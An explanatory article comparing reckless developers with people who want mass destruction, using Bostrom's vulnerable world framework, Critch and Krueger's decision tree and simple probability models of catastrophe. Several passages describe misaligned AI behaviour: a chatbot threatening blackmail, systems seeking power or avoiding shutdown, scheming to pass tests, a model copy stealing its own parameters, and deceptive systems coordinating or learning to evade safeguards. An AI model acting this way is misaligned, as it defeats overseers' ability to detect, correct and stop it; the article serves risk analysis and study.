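# Reckless and Apocalyptic Actors in Catastrophic Technology Risk

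## What separates a reckless actor from one who wants destruction?

Some people would deliberately use technology to kill a large share of humanity or wreck the world economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named them the "apocalyptic residual" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Other people don't want such a catastrophe but would still use a technology that could cause one, because they misjudge the danger, never look into it, or accept it in pursuit of another goal. They matter a good deal in artificial intelligence (AI), where a system that its makers fail to control might do enormous harm that no human wanted.

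### Easy nukes

Bostrom's argument starts from the lucky fact that atomic bombs are hard to make. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and partly for that reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that a bomb could be made from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell colleagues why they should stop publishing, and physicists elsewhere would have discovered the method independently. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate window panes, but in Bostrom's scenario nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and the merely curious would still destroy many cities. In his optimistic version,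 people end up living in a police state without glass or electricity.

The scenario depends on three features of the present world order, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it. Global governance is also too weak to reliably solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, actors have a wide range of motives. Many care a great deal about money, power, status or comfort, while a few, the apocalyptic residual, "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves".

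A Type-1 vulnerability exists when, under those conditions, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes "civilizational devastation" extremely likely. Bostrom defines this devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting longer than a decade. The two World Wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less.

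The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive each use needs to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people need a year of hard work to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and Bostrom would expect civilization to end within a few years. Ending civilization with the glass-and-battery bomb would take hundreds of people each destroying a city, but they would not need to coordinate or even know of each other.

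The damage therefore depends on the overlap between the residual and the capable actors, meaning the people, firms or states able to build or obtain the technology at a given time. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as motives. An extortionist wants money, and a curious person wants to see what happens. Apart from the deluded, they all know what the device does and set it off anyway.

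Every explosion in the story needs somebody who chooses it. With AI, there may be no such person.

### Misaligned AI

Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can give a system goals that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society, depending on the context. This definition includes mild cases, such as when an early version of one leading chatbot made unintended threats to blackmail and hack a user. According to the report, it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse.

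A misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals, including gaining power over people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI that companies use internally, describes one possible explanation, called the instrumental convergence hypothesis. It holds that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help a system achieve almost any long-term goal, so these intermediate goals are likely to emerge. The hypothesis doesn't require malice, or that the system "want" power or "fear" shutdown in any human sense. A misaligned system might also scheme, which means pretending to be aligned while covertly pursuing its own goals, and this would make it look safe to the people deciding whether to use it.

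Deployment means putting an AI system in a position to affect the world, whether by releasing it publicly or by using it inside the developer's company. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also count as deployment the moment when a system already in use becomes dangerous, for instance by gaining a new ability. Someone usually has to deploy the system or leave it running, but they can do so without wanting the harm that follows.

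### The reckless residual

"Reckless residual", a term modelled on Bostrom's, means the actors who don't want a catastrophe but would deploy a technology that a careful, informed assessor would judge too likely to cause one. Some are overconfident, some careless, and some gamblers.

Overconfident actors have considered the risk and misjudged it. Bostrom describes Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with an upper limit of 8, but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 in the device would contribute nothing. Nine years earlier, scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right. An honest miscalculation is reckless only when a careful assessor with the same information would have seen that the calculation was too unreliable to risk so much on.

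Careless actors did not check for the risk and may have no opinion about it. For example, a company can test at length whether its product works but never investigate what the product would do if it had the chance to escape supervision.

Gamblers know the risk and accept it. Bostrom imagines that careful work had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1%, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years of study. He is unsure what the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, would have done, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

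Real people will often be a mixture. Anyone who stands to gain a lot from deploying a system has a motive to believe the risk is small, and perhaps to avoid examining it closely. Overconfidence also becomes more dangerous when many actors can each act alone. Even if they all mean well, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group, so a harmful act becomes more likely as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse".

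Bostrom's categories help place reckless actors on a scale of intent, with the Type-0 vulnerability at the bottom and the apocalyptic residual at the top. A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology that carries a hidden risk and whose discovery leads by default to inadvertent devastation. His example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" even though prior analysis had found the chance of that negligible. In endnote 26, he describes Type-0 as a limiting case of Type-1 that requires "zero ill-intentioned actors", only normally responsible ones who proceed after ordinary scrutiny.

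Reckless actors fall between the unlucky physicists and the destroyers. They have no more ill will than the physicists, but they differ in how they handle scrutiny of the risk. Careless actors skip it, overconfident actors do it badly, and gamblers may do it well but override the result. Gamblers are closer to the destroyers than the other two are, because they foresee that catastrophe is possible and proceed anyway.

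Bostrom classifies the 1% gamble separately, as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to use that ability. The harm in the gamble is the risk imposed on everyone else. In endnote 29, he applies the idea to a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its own AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

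The word "residual" fits reckless actors poorly. Bostrom's apocalyptic actors are a residual because their motives are rare. But Type-2a incentives affect a wide range of normally motivated actors, and if those incentives are strong enough, most actors able to build the technology would gamble and so belong to the reckless group.

### Sorting AI catastrophes by state of mind and by intent

The AI researchers Critch and Krueger worked out a decision tree for a narrower and worse class of events than civilizational devastation. They call an AI system "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop it. In their usage, a prepotent system is misaligned if the human species would not survive it. For any deployment of a misaligned prepotent system, they go through these questions and stop at the first yes.

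| Question | Name of the event | Actors involved |
|---|---|---|
| Was no single team primarily responsible for developing it? | Uncoordinated development | Several teams, perhaps all well-meaning |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was or would become prepotent? | Unrecognised prepotence | Overconfident or careless developers |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was or would become misaligned? | Unrecognised misalignment | Overconfident or careless developers |
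| Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? | Involuntary deployment | Developers who lost control, thieves, or the AI system itself |
| None of these | Voluntary deployment | Indifferent, malicious or confused people |

Most of the risks in the tree don't require anyone to intend harm. In one example of uncoordinated development, one group runs a powerful system that lacks some key ability, another group publishes an algorithm, and the system learns the missing ability from it. Unrecognised prepotence can result from carelessness, when developers never attempt an assessment, or from overconfidence, when they fail to complete an accurate one. An involuntary deployment can be an accident like a power-plant meltdown, where someone is responsible but nobody did it on purpose. It can also result from theft by people who may not know what they have stolen.

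Even voluntary deployment involves fewer people who want destruction than one might expect. The malicious actor in Critch and Krueger's example is a military or terrorist organisation that hopes to control the AI and threaten particular adversaries with it. The confused actor is a developer who would normally care about human welfare but has been persuaded by a bad moral argument. The indifferent actor pursues some other goal, knowing that human extinction will be an inevitable side effect. This actor is a borderline case because they don't want the extinction they know they will cause. Bostrom defines the apocalyptic residual by what people would do rather than what they want, so it seems to include the indifferent actor.

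Developers who knowingly gamble are hard to place in Critch and Krueger's tree because its questions have yes-or-no answers. Suppose a team estimates a one-in-five chance that its system is misaligned and deploys it. If the system turns out to be misaligned, it isn't clear whether the team failed to recognise this. Critch and Krueger do discuss development races, in which competing teams take risks that society would consider irresponsible, but they treat these races as a social condition that makes the events in the tree more likely.

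*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios by who, if anyone, intends omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. The categories are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one in that order. In the paper's unintentional scenario, robots have taken over production and politics, solar panels replace farmland because farming is no longer profitable, and most of the remaining humans starve.

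Critch and Tsimerman's category of intentional omnicide is much wider than the apocalyptic residual. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, so if someone means to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies as a result, they count the omnicide as intentional. In their scenario for states, governments program fleets of military drones with fixed red lines, one automated counterattack sets off another, and the war escalates too fast for leaders who might have wanted to reverse it. In their scenario for institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. These leaders and executives mean to kill some people and are gambling with the survival of everyone else, but that is different from wanting to destroy civilization.

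This taxonomy can classify omnicide caused by a reckless developer's AI system as either unintentional or intentional. It is unintentional if the system kills people as a by-product of something else, and intentional if the system itself forms the intent to kill, even though the developer may have made the same mistake in both cases. Critch and Krueger's focus on what the developers knew and chose is therefore more useful for comparing reckless people with destructive ones, although it leaves out the gamblers.

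### A developer who accepts a 20% chance of extinction

A developer might deploy a new system believing that it has a 20% chance of causing human extinction and an 80% chance of bringing great benefits.

This developer does not want destruction. They would deploy the system with relief if they learned it was certainly safe, and stop if they learned it would certainly kill everyone. Someone who wants civilization destroyed would lose interest in the safe system and deploy the lethal one. The two actors differ less in the consequences of what they do. A 20% chance that everyone dies means an expected loss of 20% of humanity, which is above Bostrom's 15% threshold for devastation. The distinction also matters less as the risk rises. A developer who would deploy at a 99% chance of killing everyone still hopes that no one dies, but it is hard to see why that should reassure anyone else.

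Whether the developer is even reckless is harder to say, because the definition turns on what a careful assessor would find too likely. One might think that 20% settles it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that much higher risks can be worth taking. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, since everyone now alive will die fairly soon without some radical advance in medicine. In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, they have about 1,400, because medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. With x as the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy if

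(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. At 20%, the expected remaining life is 1,120 years. Even if success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the gamble would come out slightly ahead, at 48 years against 40.

The model supports the developer less strongly than it appears to from those numbers. It compares launching at once with never launching, and a real developer can usually wait. When Bostrom allows for safety research lowering the risk over time, the best delay depends on the initial risk and the speed of progress. It is typically a single-digit number of years, although launching immediately is often best when the initial risk is low. He also counts only the interests of people who already exist. As he notes, earlier work that included future generations found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. The developer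 would also be deciding for some eight billion people, whereas a heart patient consents to the operation.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. His disagreement with the paper is about how much risk is tolerable, and neither side needs to assume that the developer wants anyone dead. The 20% developer is taking a gamble, which is reckless if waiting would reduce the risk without causing unacceptable harm. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and who expects little from further safety research, could consistently disagree.

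## How does the size of each group turn into a chance of catastrophe?

Even one developer who would accept a 20% chance of extinction is dangerous. Most reckless actors would take smaller risks, though, and most people who want destruction could not bring it about. Comparing the two groups requires estimating how many members of each can act and how often their acts would end in catastrophe. Simple probability theory combines these estimates into a chance of catastrophe for each group.

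### A model with three numbers

Let N be the number of capable actors over some period, such as a decade. Let p be the chance that a given actor would take the dangerous step. For a destroyer, the step is an attack, and for a reckless developer, it is deploying a system that a careful assessor would hold back. Let q be the chance that one such step ends in catastrophe.

An actor causes a catastrophe only if they take the step and it ends badly, which has probability pq. The chance that they don't cause one is 1 − pq. If the actors are independent, meaning that the behaviour and luck of one have no bearing on those of the others, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − pq multiplied by itself N times. The total risk is what remains:

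1 − (1 − pq)^N

As long as pq is small, the chance of catastrophe depends almost entirely on Npq. The chance is about 1% when Npq is 0.01, 63% when it is 1, and more than 99% when it is 5.

The cases in this table are illustrations. None of the numbers is an estimate for a real group.

| Illustration | N | p | q | Npq | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, recklessness common | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | About 26% |
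| Ten developers, destroyers rare | 10 | One in a million | 0.5 | 0.000005 | About 5 in a million |
| A weapon that 100 million people can make, destroyers rare | 100 million | One in a million | 0.01 | 1 | About 63% |

When recklessness is common, about three of the ten developers can be expected to deploy a dangerous system, and each deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that the same ten include a destroyer is only one in 100,000, so even though a destroyer would succeed half the time, the chance of catastrophe is only one in 200,000. About 100 people would try to use the widely available weapon, and although each would have only a 1% chance of success, it is more likely than not that at least one would succeed.

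Rare motives are therefore a serious danger only when many actors are capable of causing a catastrophe. If one actor in a million is a destroyer and destroyers succeed half the time, it takes about 600,000 capable actors to produce a 26% risk. Common motives are dangerous even among a few actors, since ten developers produce the same 26% risk when recklessness is common, and two still produce a risk of about 6%.

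Bostrom reaches the same conclusion without a formula when he compares his types of vulnerability. He writes that it would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. It becomes worrying when normally motivated actors have an incentive to strike, for example because each side fears that the other will strike first. In a Type-1 vulnerability, by contrast, destruction appeals to very few people, but a great many are capable of it.

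The "handful" can be larger than the number of nuclear states. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for a significant part of the Cold War the United States delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several rungs down the chain of command. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Counting only AI companies can also give too low a number. If each of ten companies had 1,000 employees who could single-handedly turn its most powerful system to destruction, N for destroyers would be 10,000 instead of ten. The risk from them would rise a thousandfold, from 5 in a million to about 0.5%, which is still far below 26%.

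The formula also assumes that one bad outcome is enough for a catastrophe. This fits Bostrom's pathogen but not his glass-and-battery bomb. Suppose it took 300 attacks with the bomb to devastate civilization, and each destroyer made only one attempt. If 100 million people could build the bomb, about 100 would try, which is too few even if all of them succeeded. If eight billion people could build it, about 8,000 would try, and they could devastate civilization even if most of them failed.

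Similarly, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that many misaligned AI systems, each capable of only limited harm, could together cause a catastrophe. In that case, the formula would overstate the risk from one reckless developer and be of little use for estimating the risk from a whole industry of them.

### Why the chance of catastrophe differs between the groups

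Destroyers try to make q as high as they can. They choose the time and place for the greatest damage, and they may not care whether they survive. But they usually have to do something difficult in secret, without hiring openly or testing the weapon at full scale, so most attempts may fail. The table therefore uses two values of q for destroyers. A value of 50% might suit someone who already controls a frontier developer and its resources, and 1% might suit an amateur with a recipe.

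Reckless actors want q to be low, since a catastrophe would ruin their project and could kill them and their families. Carlsmith thinks that even very incautious developers are likely to test a system extensively before they deploy it, because a system that plainly misbehaves is of little use to them. But reckless actors can work openly, with large budgets and skilled staff, and they don't have to succeed at anything destructive, because being wrong about what they have built can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

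With most technologies, this difference in aim would keep accidents much smaller than attacks. A reactor meltdown does great damage, but nothing steers the contamination toward a goal. Carlsmith argues that AI is different because a capable system with the wrong objectives could work to gain power and defeat efforts to contain it. The developer's mistake would still be an accident, but the system causing the damage would be as purposeful as an attacker.

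Testing also lowers q by less than it seems. Developers will fix or discard the systems that misbehave in tests, so the misaligned systems that reach deployment will tend to be those that behaved well. Some may have behaved well because their problems appear only in situations the tests didn't cover, and others because they were scheming.

A developer can also be wrong about q because the analysis behind it is wrong. Bostrom argues that when the risk of a physics experiment appears negligible, a hidden flaw in the calculation is far more likely than extraordinarily bad luck. The scientists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere seem to have known that their analysis could be flawed. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental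 basis.

Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is unsound, in which case the true chance is 10%. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error, so lowering the original estimate would barely change the total.

Layers of protection can mislead in the same way. AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards so that the others still hold if one fails. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that how well this works depends on how far the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Three safeguards that each fail 20% of the time will fail together 0.8% of the time if their failures are unrelated. If the same weakness causes all their failures, they will fail together 20% of the time, and the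 developer might believe that q is 25 times lower than it is.

### What happens when actors make the same mistakes

The formula also requires actors to be independent of each other, but AI developers are not. They read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and compete for the same customers. If each of ten developers has a 30% chance of being reckless, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If instead either all ten are reckless or none is, the chance is 30%.

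Reality probably lies between these extremes. If the industry is equally likely to be lax, with each developer having a 50% chance of being reckless, or cautious, with each having a 10% chance, the average is still 30%. The chance that at least one developer is reckless is then about 83%, much closer to the figure for separate errors. Carlsmith makes a similar argument. He accepts that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated, for instance because aligning AI turns out to be easy or hard for everyone. But he argues that if safety depends on substantial caution, having more developers makes it more likely that one of them is overconfident, indifferent to social costs or unusually tolerant of risk.

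The chance of catastrophe also depends on whether the systems fail together. For example, ten developers might use the same training method, with a 10% chance that it has a flaw that turns every reckless deployment into a catastrophe. This table applies both kinds of correlation to the ten developers, again only as an illustration.

| | Systems fail separately | Systems all fail or none does |
|---|---|---|
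| Developers err separately | 26% | 10% |
| Developers all err or none does | 20% | 3% |

Shared judgement alone reduces the risk modestly, from 26% to 20%. Shared technical failure reduces it more, because if the method is sound, even ten reckless deployments cause no catastrophe. Correlation lowers the chance of catastrophe here only because the average values of p and q stay the same. If the shared method were more likely to be flawed than the alternatives, sharing it might not reduce the risk.

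Researchers disagree about how similar advanced AI systems will be. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger argues, in the online discussion of his *Homogeneity vs Heterogeneity in AI Takeoff Scenarios* (2020), that the training needed to build a generally capable system will be much the same everywhere, and that adapting such a system to particular tasks won't change whether it is aligned. He also thinks many organisations will copy others' approaches even after those approaches have proved to have safety problems. A critic in the discussion replies that alignment depends significantly on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a system to a task, and that this will vary a lot between uses. The critic still expects systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people will put in the effort to align them.

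The case of 100 million people with a weapon is even more sensitive to shared failure. Its 63% risk assumes that the 100 or so people who try will succeed or fail independently. If there is instead a 1% chance that the recipe works for all of them, and otherwise it works for none, the total risk falls to about 1%. Additional attempts add much less risk when they are likely to fail for the same reason.

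The value of p may also change with N. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the same kind of formula for well-meaning actors who misjudge a harmful project, but they show that rational actors would become more cautious as their number grew. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, similarly argues that such actors would not settle on simply following their own impressions. Competition can instead raise p. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which one developer cuts back on safety to gain a lead, its rivals do the same to keep up, and the first then has a reason to cut back further.

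The value of p can also rise among destroyers. Bostrom suggests that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, people everywhere would have the idea in mind, which makes it more plausible that others would act on it.

### Responses to failed attempts

The formula adds up attempts as though nobody reacted to them. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) make this objection for a case where the "actors" are parts of an AI deployment, such as a single copy of a model together with the software that monitors it. They call it naive to assign every part the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, because a developer who caught one copy competently trying to steal its own parameters would probably increase scrutiny of all similar copies.

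To show how much this matters, Clymer and colleagues consider a strict policy under which the developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one clear and competent attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of this, once attempts have begun, is

P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

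It is hard to imagine a response to the first arrest that would prevent any more attempts with the widely available weapon. Arresting one person doesn't disarm the other destroyers among 100 million capable people, and news of the arrest might inspire some of them. If the response did somehow prevent any more attempts, and the authorities caught half of all attempts, then by the same reasoning the risk would fall from 63% to about 2%.

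With ten developers, it is much easier to imagine a response that reaches everyone, since a government could order all ten to stop. But a reckless deployment that happens not to cause a catastrophe may look like a successful product, whereas a bomb that doesn't explode is evidence of a crime. If q is 10%, about nine out of ten reckless deployments will cause no catastrophe, and each of those may encourage the next.

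The effect depends on how many of these deployments end in a visible near miss. Suppose the ten developers decide one after another, and 30% of reckless deployments go wrong alarmingly enough to make everyone stop, 10% end in catastrophe, and 60% seem fine. The total risk is then about 18%, compared with 26% if near misses never happen or if nobody recognises or responds to them.

AI systems might also make near misses less informative. Clymer and colleagues warn that a system whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn about the safeguards and do better next time. They also consider many systems misbehaving at once, before developers can respond. Hubinger expects something like this if deceptive systems share goals, because they could wait for the best moment and act together. His critic doubts that deception would stay hidden for so long, because less capable systems would probably deceive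 people for smaller gains first, for example by persuading a chief executive to hand over a company's money, and people would learn from that.

### Would halving the number of willing actors help?

Bostrom argues that changing people's motives so that fewer are willing to act would do little to reduce the risk from a Type-1 vulnerability. Halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by far less than half, and he finds a reduction of 5% or 10% more plausible.

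His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, the number may be roughly as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. So the number of destroyers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain over several orders of magnitude. One would be enough with some technologies, while others would take hundreds or many thousands. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed falls between its old size and its new one.

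A worked example gives a result in Bostrom's range. Suppose 1,000 destroyers can use the technology, and the number needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. The 1,000 destroyers cover three of these tenfold ranges. Halving their number removes about 0.3 of the last range, because a factor of two is about three-tenths of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. The risk therefore falls by about 0.3 out of 3, or 10%. A million destroyers cover six ranges, so halving their number reduces the risk by 5%.

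The formula with fixed numbers gives a more hopeful answer. For the widely available weapon, halving p lowers the risk from 63% to 39%, a reduction of more than a third. The reduction is this large because the example assumes a level of danger at which the number of destroyers matters. Bostrom's argument averages over technologies for most of which the number doesn't matter, either because the weapon is so destructive that half the residual would be enough to cause a catastrophe or because even the full residual would be too small to cause one.

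For the ten developers, halving p from 0.3 to 0.15 nearly halves the risk, from 26% to 14%. Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to this case, and he doesn't claim that it should. He writes that Type-2a vulnerabilities involve few capable actors, so shifting the preferences of even a few powerful states could be very helpful. A technology that favoured striking first would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks such a change would be difficult, but easier than persuading almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

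The size of the capable group matters more here than whether its members are reckless or destructive. Bostrom is generally pessimistic about Type-1 vulnerabilities, but he makes an exception for the early years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could then meaningfully reduce the risk from destroyers.

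Under some conditions, halving the number of reckless developers would reduce the risk only slightly. If their systems all fail or none does, as in the right-hand column of the second table, and the developers err independently, halving p lowers the risk only from 9.7% to 8.0%. When the shared method is flawed, one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and there will probably still be at least one after p is halved. This is close to the situation Bostrom describes for the most destructive weapons.

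Repeated decisions also weaken the effect of halving p. Carlsmith notes that small risks can accumulate over time and across many actors, and a developer that releases a new system every year faces the same choice each time. If each of the ten developers makes five such decisions, all independent and with the original values of p and q, the total risk is 78%. Halving p reduces it by about a third, to 53%.

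One developer becoming careful on its own reduces the total risk even less. If one of the ten stopped taking any risk and the others carried on as before, the total would fall only from 26% to 24%. If p were halved across the industry but the number of capable developers doubled to 20, the total would still be 26%.

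## How many people would destroy civilization on purpose?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide whom no punishment would deter. Nobody has counted them, but researchers have catalogued people who wanted to destroy the world and surveyed the public about destructive wishes. Estimating the total from either source takes a good deal of guesswork.

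### One in a million

Bostrom argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that for any given action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would take it. His figure is a judgement based on this argument, which implies that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass destruction.

Human diversity is a good reason to think the fraction of people who would destroy civilization on purpose is above zero, but it doesn't show that the fraction is as high as one in a million. One in a billion would be just as consistent with human diversity, and would mean about eight people. If the fraction were far below one in eight billion, there would probably be no such person alive.

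Bostrom comes closest to offering evidence in an endnote about hackers. Some have shut down a city's services to extort money, and others seem to have caused economic damage out of ideology or curiosity, so the motives he lists do exist. He adds that far fewer people would use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, because they do much more harm than cyberattacks, but he doesn't estimate how many fewer.

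Bostrom's figure also covers people who would do something less extreme than ending civilization, since he imagines each of them destroying one city. An extortionist might destroy a city and still be horrified by the collapse of civilization, even though thousands of extortionists could together cause it. Fewer people would press a single button that they knew would end civilization.

### Aum Shinrikyo

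The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group to have combined a belief in the end of the world with a serious effort to get weapons of mass destruction. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) describes its beliefs as a mixture of Buddhism, Hinduism and Christianity. From Christianity it took the idea of Armageddon, which it expected to be a third world war that only people with "great karma" and those under Aum's protection would survive.

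In 1995 members of Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people. Torres interprets the attack as an attempt to start the apocalypse, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the same motive. According to other accounts, Aum's leaders expected a police raid and wanted to disrupt it. Both motives could be true. Bostrom notes that the group had also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks it would probably have used them.

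Aum was large and rich for a group of this kind. Commonly cited estimates give it about 10,000 followers in Japan and perhaps 30,000 in Russia, with assets of up to a billion dollars. It still fell far short of its aims. Its biological programme never produced an effective weapon, and the subway attack, which it prepared in haste, did not lead to a world war.

Most of the followers had joined a religion and knew nothing about the weapons. If 100 people knew what the leaders intended and were willing to help, they would have been slightly less than one in a million of Japan's 125 million people at the time. A single group could therefore bring one country close to Bostrom's figure. But those 100 people would have been only about one in 57 million of the world's population. Reaching one in a million worldwide would have taken 57 such groups, or thousands of people acting alone whom no one ever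 noticed.

Even these 100 may not have wanted to end civilization permanently. They expected to survive the war, so they probably had plans for what came after it.

### Who would press the button?

Torres has probably done the most to catalogue people who might want to destroy the world. In *Agential Risks*, Torres imagines that everyone on Earth can reach a "doomsday button". To press it to cause human extinction, a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Torres found no notable group that had combined the two. In 1997, 39 members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves, believing that they would board a spacecraft, but they didn't try to kill the rest of humanity. Aum's members were willing to see most other people die but weren't willing to die themselves.

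These conditions rule out most of the actors that people worry about. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. North Korea's leaders might want to rule more territory, but a nuclear winter would make any territory harder to control. States and political terrorists could still devastate civilization unintentionally, by miscalculating.

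Torres's typology of those who remain includes superintelligent AI and several kinds of people:

- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must end before God or some other power can save it.
- Radical environmentalists might see human extinction as the only way to save other species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement would like humanity to die out, but it rejects violence and coercion.
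- Some negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimising suffering, might conclude that a world without people would be best. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out this implication in 1958, as a problem for the theory.
- "Idiosyncratic" actors have a private grievance or simply want to kill as many people as possible before they die. Torres suspects that this group has the most potential members.

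The evidence about the last group comes from individual cases, such as the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999. Torres thinks they would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button, and that James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in 2010, probably would have too. These are guesses. The teenagers attacked their own school, apparently in revenge for bullying. Lee called children "future catastrophic pollution" and wanted people to stop having them, but he also demanded new television programmes about improving the natural world, which suggests he still hoped to persuade people.

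Even groups with published beliefs are hard to classify. In one of the two works, Torres treats Islamic State as a political organisation that would not use weapons of total destruction because using them would ruin its plans for the Middle East. The other work includes it among movements that have advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". Since specialists can't easily determine what a well-documented group wanted, any count of unknown individuals will be rough.

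Torres expects mistakes to threaten civilization more than malice if dangerous technologies become widely accessible. If 500 people each had a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance of disaster within a decade would be about 99%. If nobody pressed it by accident but one person in a million would press it deliberately, as Bostrom supposes, the chance that the 500 included such a person would be about 0.05%. The 1% accident rate is invented and is 10,000 times Bostrom's figure, but it is a modest failure rate for people.

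### The need for chaos

Surveys appear to show that far more people want destruction. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) found that some Americans spread hostile political rumours because they want to "burn down" the political order and hope to gain status in the process. Across eight studies, a high "need for chaos" strongly predicted people's motivation to share them, even after accounting for party loyalty.

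An earlier version of the work, *A Need for Chaos and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, drew on surveys of 5,157 people in the United States, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory*. It reported that chaotic motivations had "some hold" in up to 40% of Americans. About 40% of participants agreed that the country's social institutions were beyond fixing and that people needed to tear them down and start over, and 24% agreed with burning society to the ground. Another survey statement, which comes close to an apocalyptic wish, describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

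If Bostrom's figure were right for the United States, and everyone in the residual came from that 40%, only one in 400,000 of the 40% would belong to the residual. There are several reasons to expect a gap this large. Agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and many people who say they want to tear down institutions presumably want different ones. People who hope to gain status from the chaos also need a society to survive so that they can enjoy that status. The researchers set out to explain why people share rumours, which is much easier than killing anyone.

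The need for chaos may also be temporary. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* explains that Petersen and colleagues see it as a destructive mindset that develops when people who care strongly about status feel rejected or marginalised, rather than as a stable personality trait. Someone who agrees with every statement this year might not do so next year. In a study of four English-speaking countries, Arceneaux and colleagues found that some people with chaotic motives wanted to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. The second group sounds more like the apocalyptic residual, but enjoying the idea of destruction doesn't mean that someone would cause it.

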